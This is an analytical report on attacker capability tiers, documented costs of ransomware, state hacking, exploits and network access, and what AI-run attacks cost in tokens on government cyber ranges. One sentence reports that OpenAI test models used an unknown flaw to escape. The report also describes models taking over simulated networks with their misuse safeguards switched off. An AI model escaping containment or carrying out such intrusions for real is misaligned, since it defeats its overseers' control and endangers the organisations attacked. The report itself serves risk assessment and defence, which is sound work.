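Technical sophistication and domain knowledge are separate because a microbiologist may have little skill with AI models and a programmer may know no microbiology. Money and infrastructure are also separate, as in RAND's definitions, so financial capacity covers only what the attacker could still buy.

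Zhang took the tiers for organisation from research on 254 terrorist groups and those for domain knowledge from studies of how people acquire skills. Many of these studies concern tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot learn from a manual alone. The tiers for money and time are based more directly on records of past attacks.

### The financial tiers and RAND's budgets

To set the financial tiers, Zhang looked for clusters in what attackers had spent, then checked those clusters against the prices of AI computing, malware and laboratory equipment. The table compares the resulting tiers with RAND's budgets. Historical costs are in 2026 dollars.

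| Zhang's tier | Range | Attacks that anchor it | RAND levels with budgets in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | The stabbing of a British MP in 2010 (at most about $75) | OC1 |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | An attempt to bomb German trains in 2006; an attempt to bomb an airliner in 2009 | OC2, and OC3 up to $50,000 |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | The attacks of 11 September 2001 (about $900,000) | The rest of OC3 |
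| High | $1 million to $10 million | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti gang | OC4 |
| Substantial | Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme (about $69 million) | OC5, up to $1 billion |

Three of Zhang's four boundaries match RAND's, and the other is at $50,000 instead of $10,000. This agreement is probably not independent support for RAND's figures, because Zhang used RAND's definitions to choose the attributes and knew how RAND had divided up money. The largest body of evidence, Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, provides little evidence about the upper boundaries, because nearly all the plots cost less than $50,000. The tiers above $50,000 depend on a few well-known cases, and Zhang calls the top tier a preliminary attempt.

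Nearly all the anchoring cases are also physical attacks. Only the Conti gang attacked by computer, so the match is very weak evidence about whether RAND's budgets fit what hackers spend.

The cases also differ in scope. The stabbing was a single act, the Conti figure covers a gang's spending over a year, and the sarin figure covers a whole weapons programme. Zhang defines financial capacity as the capital available to an attacker, which may be much more than the attacker spent. For example, a man who bought a knife for a few dollars may have had $20,000 in the bank. RAND's budgets, by contrast, are for single operations.

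The evidence on time has a similar weakness. For physical attacks, Zhang used an American database of 1,360 terrorism cases, of which 272 had usable dates. A quarter of those took up to 20 days to plan, half took up to 95 days, and a quarter took 286 days or more. For computer attacks, Zhang used data from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before someone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. About 42% of the intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months.

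Zhang acknowledges that one source covers preparation and the other covers the period after a break-in. The Mandiant figure also depends heavily on the defender, since a patient spy whom an alert company catches on the third day counts as a short intrusion. Zhang treats both sources as rough guides, which seems right, but the tiers for time are therefore much less well supported than the percentages make them appear.

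### A gang on paper

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a criminal group of five people who want quick money. The group's profile has a code for each attribute.

| Attribute and code | What the tier means | Zhang's description of the gang |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication, tier 3 | Builds tools and workflows around AI models | Intermediate fluency with AI |
| Domain knowledge, tier 2 | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions | Limited knowledge of the target |
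| Organisation, tier 2 | Roughly four to twelve people with an informal leader | Five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure, tier 3 | Owns and controls purpose-built infrastructure | Rented infrastructure and commercially available tools |
| Money, tier 3 | $50,000 to $1 million | Moderate resources |
| Time, tier 2 | A day to a week | Short, with an eye to quick payoffs |

The gang's weak point is knowledge of the target, so an AI model would probably help most there. Zhang suggests testing whether a model speeds up research on a target and lowers the expertise needed for particular attacks. The test should run over several linked sessions, since a group can return to a task and divide the work. No one would have arrived at this design from a single score for the gang's overall strength.

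Two of the gang's codes look too high. Zhang calls the second tier of technical sophistication "Intermediate", yet puts the gang, which has intermediate fluency, in the third. The gang's infrastructure also belongs below the third tier by Zhang's definition, because somebody else owns it and can withdraw it. The other worked example, a radicalised graduate researcher who has barely gone beyond consumer AI services, also has a technical code one tier too high.

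These slips are easy to fix, but they suggest that separate analysts might code the same attacker differently. Zhang checked the taxonomy against a published list of thirteen conditions for a good classification, such as having no duplicate categories. This tests the design, but not whether two people who read the same description would fill in the same six codes. Until somebody tests that, the precision of a profile is somewhat doubtful. Zhang lets analysts enter a range of tiers where they are unsure, which should help.

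### Where to put Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Zhang uses the cult only to anchor the top financial tier, but most of a profile is easy to sketch. Aum had far more than $10 million, worked for years and owned its production facilities. It had thousands of followers, some with scientific training, though few worked on weapons. The code for skill with AI would stay blank.

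RAND designed its ladder for a different kind of attack, so the comparison can only be about resources. On budget alone, Aum belongs at OC5, since it spent about seven times the OC4 maximum. But Aum had none of the state powers that go with that level, such as legal cover and access to intercepted communications. An analyst who looks at those powers would put the cult nearer to OC3. Either level leaves out something important about the attacker, whereas a profile can record both the large budget and the missing powers.

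Spending was also a poor guide to how many people died. Aum's programme cost more than seventy times as much as the attacks of 11 September, but its subway attack killed fewer than twenty people, compared with nearly 3,000 on 11 September.

A profile can still mislead someone who reads only one line of it. Zhang describes the top financial tier as reflecting the capabilities of states and near-states, but the tier has no upper limit, so it includes both a cult with $69 million and a government that spends $10 billion. Having $69 million doesn't make the cult resemble a state in any other respect.

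### Why people still use ladders

Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 different profiles, because five attributes have five tiers each and infrastructure has four. A ladder like RAND's keeps only five combinations. That is a drastic simplification, but it makes it practical to write a security standard for each level. A company can then promise its customers protection against OC3 in one line, and an engineer can look up what the promise requires.

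The larger difficulty is that profiles have no natural order. Zhang's criminal gang has more skill with AI, organisation, infrastructure and money than the graduate researcher, who has more domain knowledge and time. A defence that stops the gang may therefore not stop the researcher. Adding up the codes would not help, because the totals, 15 for the gang and 13 for the researcher, make two very different attackers look nearly the same. RAND's single scale avoids this difficulty by design.

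The Defense Science Board used its ladder to make recommendations that a minister with no technical training can follow and act on. It judged that protecting every military system from the most advanced attackers was neither feasible nor affordable. It recommended ordinary defences against the low and middle tiers, and relied mainly on deterrence against the top ones. The Board estimated that better defences against the low and middle tiers would cost less than $50 million a year and take 6 to 18 months. Protecting nuclear forces and a selected set of other weapons against the strongest attackers would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years.

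An analyst can convert a profile to a level by choosing the lowest level whose team matches or exceeds the attacker on every attribute. The five-person gang, which plans to spend no more than a week, goes to OC3 because of its size and money. Aum goes to OC5 because of its money alone. This method always rounds up. That is usually acceptable for a defender, because the error only leads to some unnecessary protection. It is more serious for a risk modeller, who would treat a hurried gang as a syndicate with months to spend, or a rich cult as one of the world's best intelligence agencies, and would then give it that level's chances of success.

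## What real attack operations have cost

RAND's report gives no data to support its dollar amounts, and Zhang's financial tiers draw mainly on terrorist plots. Better evidence about hackers comes from leaked files, prosecutions, price lists and government budgets. Nobody collected this evidence to test RAND's levels, so an analyst has to convert each figure into a cost per operation before comparing it with the budget for a level.

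### A ransomware gang's payroll

Conti was a Russian-speaking gang that encrypted companies' files and demanded ransoms to unlock them. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the gang's internal chat logs, which went back to mid-2020. In one message, a manager listed a monthly payroll of $146,294 for 81 people, who were only part of the gang, according to *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the leak. That averages about $1,800 each, within the $1,000 to $2,000 a month that Krebs on Security (2022) reported for most employees.

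Estimates of Conti's total spending differ widely. *Money Over Morals* traced 661 Bitcoin addresses that members had given for wages or expenses, and found payments of $31.2 million, including at least $21.9 million in salaries. The security company BreachQuest studied the same leak and put spending at about $6 million in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year*. At that rate, the gang would have spent about $10 million over the twenty months of chats, a third of the Bitcoin total. The Bitcoin figure measures payments, but the purpose of each address had to be inferred from the messages around it, and some addresses may also have received money unrelated to Conti.

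Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022) counted at least 700 victims, all sizeable companies. Dividing the two spending totals by 700 gives roughly $14,000 to $45,000 per victim. This estimate excludes the expenses of Conti's affiliates, freelance partners who carried out attacks for a share of the ransom (most often 80%).

Both figures are near the bottom of the OC3 range, which runs from $10,000 to $1 million. Conti's wages help explain why. Ten people on the gang's average pay would cost about $90,000 for five months, less than a tenth of the OC3 maximum. A hundred people would cost about $2.2 million for a year, so a state that paid similar wages could cover an entire OC4 team with less than a quarter of the $10 million. But RAND's teams are made up of experienced specialists, who would presumably earn more than Conti's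 average employee.

### Inboxes for the Chinese state

i-Soon was a Chinese company that hacked for government clients. Someone published more than 570 of its documents in February 2024, and two employees confirmed that they were real, according to Security Management's *Massive Data Leak Reveals Methods and Targets of Chinese Government*. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Mandiant Intelligence, also told the Star Tribune that there was every reason to think them authentic. The files did not show any unusually powerful tools.

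The clearest prices come from a March 2025 U.S. indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*. Prosecutors allege that the company i-Soon charged China's security ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. They say it worked for at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, had over 100 employees at times, and took in tens of millions of dollars between about 2016 and 2023. No court has tested these claims, because the defendants remain at large.

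A single attempt probably cost i-Soon much less than it charged per inbox. The price included profit and probably also had to cover failed attempts, since the company charged only for successes. It also sometimes hacked a victim on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer, which must have left it with some data it could not sell.

The alleged targets included the US Defense Intelligence Agency and several Asian foreign ministries. Most of these operations fit an OC3 budget, and the cheapest fit OC2, so a defender who assumed that state hacking always costs millions would have overlooked them.

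### What a zero-day sells for

An exploit is a tool that takes advantage of a software flaw. Some of the most expensive use zero-days, and buyers and sellers rarely disclose prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an online catalogue, ranks the evidence by reliability. Leaked invoices and government disclosures rank high, while brokers' price lists count only as offers and forum advertisements only as listings. In one of the better-documented sales, the security firm Azimuth received $900,000 for a way into the iPhone of a gunman in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, as the *Washington Post* reported in 2021. The catalogue also includes a leaked €960,000 invoice from the spyware company Hacking Team to Sudan, though the invoice was probably for a complete spying system.

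A recent prosecution shows that exploits are hard to value. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a company that develops exploits for Western intelligence agencies. He stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, published in February 2026. That averages up to $500,000 each. But Williams had told the FBI that he thought two of them were worth about $35 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, and the court ordered $10 million.

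The broker, Operation Zero, had advertised payments of up to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek. That offer was for complete phone exploits, while Williams sold components, so his lower pay doesn't prove that the broker exaggerated. But it shows why an analyst should not treat the highest advertised payment as the usual price.

Published price lists are more useful for comparing targets. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* lists the early 2026 offers of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. The last column shows the lowest RAND level whose maximum budget would cover the offer.

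| Target of the exploit | Crowdfense's offer | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the user | $5 million to $7 million | OC4 |
| Chrome browser, after one click | $2 million to $3 million | OC4 |
| Windows, with no action by the user | $1 million | OC3 |
| Word or Excel | $500,000 | OC3 |
| Corporate firewall (Cisco or Fortinet) | $100,000 | OC3 |
| Home router | $50,000 | OC3 |

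None of these is within the lone professional's $10,000 budget. The table probably understates what an attacker would pay, because it lists the broker's offers to people who find flaws, and the broker has to resell at a profit. The top prices have also risen quickly. Crowdfense's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to Security Affairs, while RAND's budgets are fixed dollar amounts.

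Criminal markets are cheaper. Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, said in August 2026 that exploits for known flaws in web software cost $500 to $10,000, while zero-days for corporate equipment started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000 (CNews, *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти*, 2026). These are the company's estimates from advertisements, and nobody knows how many of the exploits work. In May 2026, a seller asked $105,000 for a WordPress zero-day, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). The broker Crowdfense offers $500,000 for an exploit of the same general kind, so either the seller could not or would not deal with Crowdfense, or the exploit was worth less than the advertisement claimed.

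BI.ZONE also found that prices had stayed steady in 2026 even though attackers were using AI to look for flaws. It thought the reason was that known AI tools could not yet produce a working exploit, so criminals still had to pay specialists. That may soon change, since OpenAI's test models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape the month before.

Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a New York security firm, expects the market for exploits to become more volatile. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) argues that a zero-day in software that AI models search heavily has already lost some of its value when someone finds it, because a model may soon find the same flaw for somebody else. Buyers should assume that such an exploit will have a short life.

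### Buying a way in

An attacker can also buy access to a network that someone else has already breached. ZeroFox, a security company, found that basic access sold for under $500 by the third quarter of 2026, down from an average of $1,427 in early 2023. Administrator credentials for a company's whole Windows network averaged about $8,000. These prices appear in Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026).

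Other estimates of the price of basic access are similar. Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) reports an average of $439 for early 2026 from Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis gave the same $1,427 for early 2023, so the two companies' figures may share a source. Kommersant's *Доступ к делу* (2026) reports a median of $500 to $600 for Russian companies from BI.ZONE. Administrator access cost $2,000 to $5,000 or more.

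Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found higher asking prices on five forums in the second half of 2025, but the sellers there were concentrating on governments and large organisations. The increase is compatible with falling prices for basic access to ordinary companies.

So an amateur at OC1 could buy access to some company with half of a $1,000 budget, and a lone professional could buy control of a company's Windows network for $8,000. RAND's definitions assume that outside attackers at these levels start without access, but they can buy it within their budgets. They are limited to the access on sale, though, so someone who wants a particular AI developer's model may never see access to that developer's network advertised.

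Positive Technologies, another Russian security company, estimated the price of whole attacks after studying more than 4,300 underground advertisements, Inc. Russia reported in April 2026. It put a ransomware attack on a small firm at $358, one on a large firm with a strong security team at about $3,900, and a targeted intrusion using a zero-day at $33,000. The last estimate looks low, because BI.ZONE's prices for a zero-day alone start at $50,000.

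An earlier study by the same company gave a very different figure for ransomware, estimating that a novice would need at least $20,000, according to TahawulTech's *Positive Technologies study reveals successful cyberattacks net 5x profits*. That figure included setting up servers and buying tools, which the novice could use again, so counting start-up costs may explain much of the gap.

### What states spend

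The government figures are larger and harder to interpret. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, with another $2.6 billion for training. Its source is a March 2019 article about the department's budget request, so these figures are what the department asked for, which may differ from what it spent. RAND also cites 231 offensive operations by US spy agencies in 2011, a count from leaked documents that the *Washington Post* reported on in 2013.

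Dividing $3.7 billion by 231 gives an unreliable average of $16 million per American operation, which would be at OC5. The two figures are nine years apart and cover different organisations, and the military budget probably pays for defence as well. Even a correct average wouldn't show how spending varied between operations. If 220 operations cost $5 million each and 11 cost about $236 million each, the average would also be $16 million, but only the 11 would be at OC5.

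RAND cites an estimate that North Korea's cyber spending is $400 million to $800 million a year. It comes from a defector interviewed by the BBC in 2015, who put cyber spending at 10% to 20% of the military budget. If this is roughly right, North Korea could afford 40 to 80 operations a year at the OC4 maximum. It could also easily afford an OC5 operation costing $20 million, but a single $1 billion operation spread over three years would take 42% to 83% of its cyber budget over that period. Probably only the richest states could afford operations at the top of RAND's scale.

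### One toolset, many operations

In an example from RAND, an analyst estimates that an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000. It would be easy to conclude that any attack using it costs at least that much, but a state that already owns the exploit pays much less to use it again. This additional expense is the marginal cost, and it covers things like staff time on the new target, fresh servers and travel. The full cost also includes a share of the earlier investment:

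**cost per operation = marginal cost + (fixed investment ÷ number of operations sharing it)**

Suppose an agency spends $50 million on a set of hacking tools and uses it in 100 operations. Each operation also costs $600,000 to run.

| How the agency counts the $50 million | Cost of one operation | Level by budget |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | $600,000 | OC3 |
| Divides it among 100 operations | $600,000 + $500,000 = $1.1 million | OC4 |
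| Charges all of it to the first operation | $600,000 + $50 million = $50.6 million | OC5 |

The attack is the same in every row, but its level by budget ranges from OC3 to OC5. The level also depends on how often the agency uses the tools, which it can't know in advance. If it uses them in 125 operations, the full cost of each operation falls to $1 million, the OC3 maximum. If defenders discover the tools after five operations, the full cost of each is $10.6 million, which is in the OC5 range.

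If AI models helped defenders more quickly find the flaws the agency exploits, its exploits would have shorter lives. The $50 million would then be spread over fewer operations, raising the full cost of each. But AI might also make replacement tools cheaper to build. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger, and the answer may differ between a popular browser and an obscure piece of factory equipment.

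A defender should generally look at the marginal cost of an attack, because an agency that already has the tools will consider only the added cost of the next one. A risk modeller who wants to know how many new groups could reach a given capability level needs the full cost, since those groups would have to build or buy everything first. RAND's budgets exclude existing infrastructure, so they are closer to marginal costs.

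### Placing the cases on RAND's scale

The next table classifies the documented cases by budget, then by people and infrastructure. The second classification is rougher because the sources describe whole organisations and rarely include the number of people who worked on one attack.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Cost | Level by budget | Level by people and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against a small firm | Estimate from advertisements, 2026 | $358 | OC1 | OC1 or OC2: one person renting services |
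| Ransomware against a large firm | Estimate from advertisements, 2026 | $3,900 | OC2 | OC2: one person renting services |
| Conti, per victim | Leak from 2022, with later estimates | $14,000 to $45,000 | OC3 | OC3: a large gang with its own infrastructure |
| Conti, whole gang for a year | Estimate from the same leak | $6 million | OC4 | Near OC4 by headcount, OC3 by infrastructure |
| i-Soon, per inbox | Allegation, 2025 | $10,000 to $75,000 | OC2 or OC3 | OC4: over 100 staff and state clients |
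| The San Bernardino iPhone | Press report, 2021 | $900,000 | OC3 | OC4: a national police agency |
| US operations, on average | Budget plan for 2020 and leaked count for 2011 | $16 million | OC5 | Mostly OC4, judging by their number |

North Korea is missing because its budget comes without a number of operations.

The two placements roughly agree for the small criminal attacks. The attacker in those estimates owns almost nothing and rents each service as needed, so the price of the attack includes most of the resources used. RAND's budgets probably work best for this kind of attacker.

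Price and capability level match least well for state operations. i-Soon's client paid perhaps $50,000 for access to an inbox, but the client was a security ministry, and i-Soon already had trained staff and a collection of tools. The FBI paid $900,000 for a way into a phone it already held. RAND's definitions include state resources as well as money, so an analyst who uses only the price will place such operations too low. Using the American average will place them too high, because the budget also pays for salaries, research and preparation that may serve later operations.

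The i-Soon case could belong at OC3 instead of OC4. If three employees with ordinary tools broke into an inbox in a month, an OC3 team could easily have done the same. The company's 100 employees would matter only if the operation could call on them. A defender who doesn't know whether it could should probably plan for OC4, while a risk modeller could assign a probability to each level.

### The attacks that leave no record

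All these figures come from attacks or sales that somebody noticed. Failed attempts are mostly missing, which distorts the cost per operation. If Conti failed against nine companies for every one it extorted, the cost per attempt would be $1,400 to $4,500, and its typical operation would move from OC3 to OC2 by budget. The cost per attempt is the better comparison because RAND's levels cover failed operations too, but the leaked chats don't include the count of failures needed to calculate it.

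Many successful attacks also stay hidden. The security company BlackFog (2026) estimated that about 86% of ransomware attacks in 2025 were never publicly reported, based on 7,079 victims named on the gangs' own websites. The estimate could be too high because gangs sometimes invent or exaggerate victims, or too low because companies that paid quietly may never appear on these sites.

Evidence from the exploit market is similarly ambiguous. BI.ZONE looked for public descriptions of the zero-days that criminals advertised between January and October 2026. It could check 70% of the advertisements, and 77% of those still had no matching description by November, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). The exploits without descriptions may target real flaws that software makers still don't know about, or they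 may be fake. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, noted that the researchers offered no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims.

Access prices are also becoming harder to track. Help Net Security reported that public listings fell from about 620 a quarter in early 2025 to about 370 in early 2026. ZeroFox thought it very likely that brokers had moved to private channels after police seized their main forums. The cheap offers that remain public may therefore be a poor guide to what well-connected buyers pay. Skulkin also told Kommersant that middlemen often re-advertise the same stolen access with a different description or price, so a tally of listings can count one breach several times.

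The gaps are largest for the most capable states. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before discovery, and that an analysis of detected operations alone would underestimate how common advanced methods are. It would probably underestimate their cost too, because an agency that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on an operation will spend some of that on staying hidden. The table's only OC5 entry is an average of unrelated figures rather than the known cost of a single operation, so the public record can neither confirm nor refute RAND's $1 billion maximum.

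## What AI-run attacks cost in computing power

Researchers can measure the cost of an attack more precisely in controlled tests than from leaked payrolls and advertisements. They build a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, let an AI model attack it, and record every token the model uses. They also count failed attempts, which are missing from criminal gangs' records. However, the target is artificial, so the measured cost depends on how the researchers built it.

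### A hardened network for $168

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published its latest result on 1 December 2026. Its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

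| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an unrelated fault cut off a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. At RAND's 2024 price of $5 per million, the same tokens would have cost about $365. The drop in price is therefore a smaller change than the model's ability to carry out a successful attack with that many tokens.

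AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. It gave them a computer on the network, no login credentials and one goal, which was administrative control of the research division's systems. Several conditions favoured the attacker:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.
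- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
- One of Windows' own protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

The setup error matters most for the price. Mathur reports that it started the models from a position of "assumed compromise", so the $168 token bill covers an attack by someone already partly inside the network. Basic access to an ordinary company sells for up to $500, about three times as much. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

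Other conditions may have made the attack more expensive than necessary. AISI thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or human steering could improve the results. The model may also fail sometimes, despite its twelve successes in a row. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would produce the same streak about one time in twenty, and each success would cost roughly $215. An alert defender would affect the cost much more than this.

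### How success rises with the token budget

AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

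The models needed large token budgets to achieve these results. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average price, 30 million tokens cost about $69. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the models could not finish it.

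Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens or turns an AI can use per attempt, to keep tests affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular set limits well above the usual ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of shorter hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

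A larger token allowance can raise an attacker's success rate and still increase the number of tokens needed per success. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the success rate rises with the logarithm of the allowance, each doubling of the allowance adds about 5.4 percentage points. The table shows the tokens needed per success, assuming for simplicity that every attempt uses its whole allowance.

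| Token limit per attempt | Success rate | Attempts per success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 20 | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10.4% | 9.6 | 39 million |
| 8 million | 15.8% | 6.3 | 51 million |
| 16 million | 21.1% | 4.7 | 76 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 3.3 | 167 million |

On their difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell as token budgets grew, then rose again. They had expected the rise because, beyond some point, extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker who pays for the tokens and can retry freely would therefore do better with short attempts, though an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should allow long ones.

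Short attempts can replace long ones only if each has some chance of success. An average success rate of 5% over a set of tasks could mean that the model solves one task in twenty every time and never solves the others, in which case retrying doesn't help. On the evidence so far, fifteen attempts at The Last Ones with 2 million tokens each would probably all fail, although together they would use the same 30 million tokens.

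### The formula for cost per success

Irregular proposed a way to combine price and reliability in December 2025, in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*:

**expected cost per success = average cost per attempt ÷ success rate**

If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average and pays for the failures as well as the success. Irregular applied this formula to two of its own challenges, using a leading model of the time.

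| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Spreading through a network with a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular argued that both tasks should count as practically solved despite the model's low success rates, since many attackers can afford $965.

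Most of the $965 was spent on failed runs, which continued until they reached the limit. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average. If every success had come within the first $10 of spending, an attacker who abandoned each attempt at $10 would pay at most about $240 per success. The formula's result therefore depends on when the tester stops a run as well as on the model.

The estimates are also uncertain. The 4.16% in the table may come from one success in 24 runs, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 21%, and the expected cost between about $190 and $38,000. Even if the average cost were known precisely, an attacker who spent that much could still fail. An attacker with $1,000 could afford 24 attempts at the second challenge and would have a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance would take 71 attempts, or about $2,850.

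Some tasks are far cheaper. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models on 39 puzzles from hacking competitions, with most models limited to $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at a reported $1.16 per solved puzzle, and the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% at $1.45. Both costs look about three times too high, because each model tried every puzzle three times and the calculation seems to divide the total cost of all three rounds by the average number solved in one. If the reported figures were right, DeepSeek v4 Pro would have spent more than twice what its cap allowed. GPT-5.5's corrected cost is about 39 cents per solved puzzle.

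In the same study, the last few successes cost more. With a cap of $0.80, DeepSeek v4 Flash's solutions cost about 34 cents each after the same correction. Raising the cap to $2.10 added about a dozen solutions at roughly $1.50 each. GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 9.4% of the puzzles, had the lowest cost of all, but only because it refused 106 of its 117 attempts, and those refusals cost almost nothing.

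The formula gives no result when a model never succeeds, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a similar measure as the spending a model needs to reach a fixed score. It notes that this amount is finite only if the model can reach that score. When a model never succeeds, Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, because failure after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of a limit than failure after $2.

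### When failures have consequences

Dividing by the success rate assumes that attempts are independent, so the twentieth is as likely to succeed as the first. It also assumes that nobody notices the failures and responds to them.

The formula would overstate the cost of an attempt that builds on an earlier one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. The formula would understate the cost if repeated attempts failed for the same reason. For example, a model that misses the only way in because of a gap in its knowledge may miss it every time.

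The effect of detection depends on how many targets the attacker is willing to accept. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting a defender who then closes the route for good. The chance of ever getting in is:

**p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)**

In Irregular's second challenge, each attempt has a 4.16% chance of success (*p*). If one in ten failed attempts alerts the defender, the attacker has only a 30% chance of ever succeeding against that target, whatever the budget. If half of failed attempts alert the defender, the chance falls to 8%.

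Even with detection, an attacker who can move to another, equally vulnerable company still pays $965 per success on average. Detection makes each target less likely to fall, but it also ends the spending on that target sooner, so the two effects cancel out. Irregular makes the same distinction between attackers in its study. It recommends using cost per success for attackers who go after many targets, and warns against relying on it for a state that wants one particular system and would suffer if it were caught. A developer protecting its model weights faces the second kind of attacker.

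Tests with defenders suggest that *d* is well above zero. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that attacking models varied widely from run to run, struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in, and left warning signals on defended networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested one AI model defending a network against another. The defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines in a simulated military intelligence network. In a simulated business network, it tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. If token use rose in step with time and the attack still succeeded, a similar defender on Zero Energy would raise the price from $168 to about $500.

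### Pricing an attack phase by phase

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, introduced the practice of judging a model by how much it reduces the time, skill or money needed for each phase of an attack. They studied more than 12,000 real cases of AI involvement in cyber incidents and described seven typical attacks. They divided each attack into phases, from studying the target to achieving the final goal, and looked for bottlenecks, where human attackers need the most time, skill or money. On this view, a high test score is worrying when the model greatly reduces what attackers need to get through one of these bottlenecks.

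Suppose a hypothetical attack needs 100 hours of expert work: 60 to find a flaw, 30 to move through the network and 10 to write deceptive emails. A model that writes all the emails saves 10 hours, while one that halves the search for a flaw saves 30. If a later model does the whole search, 40 hours remain, 30 of them for moving through the network.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* similarly argues that a model can change the economics of an attack without running all of it, by speeding up the steps that used to wait for a specialist. Irregular thinks many small companies have been safe from expert attackers mainly because experts are scarce and have better targets. The paper gives no measured costs, but the reasoning is sound if expertise was the constraint.

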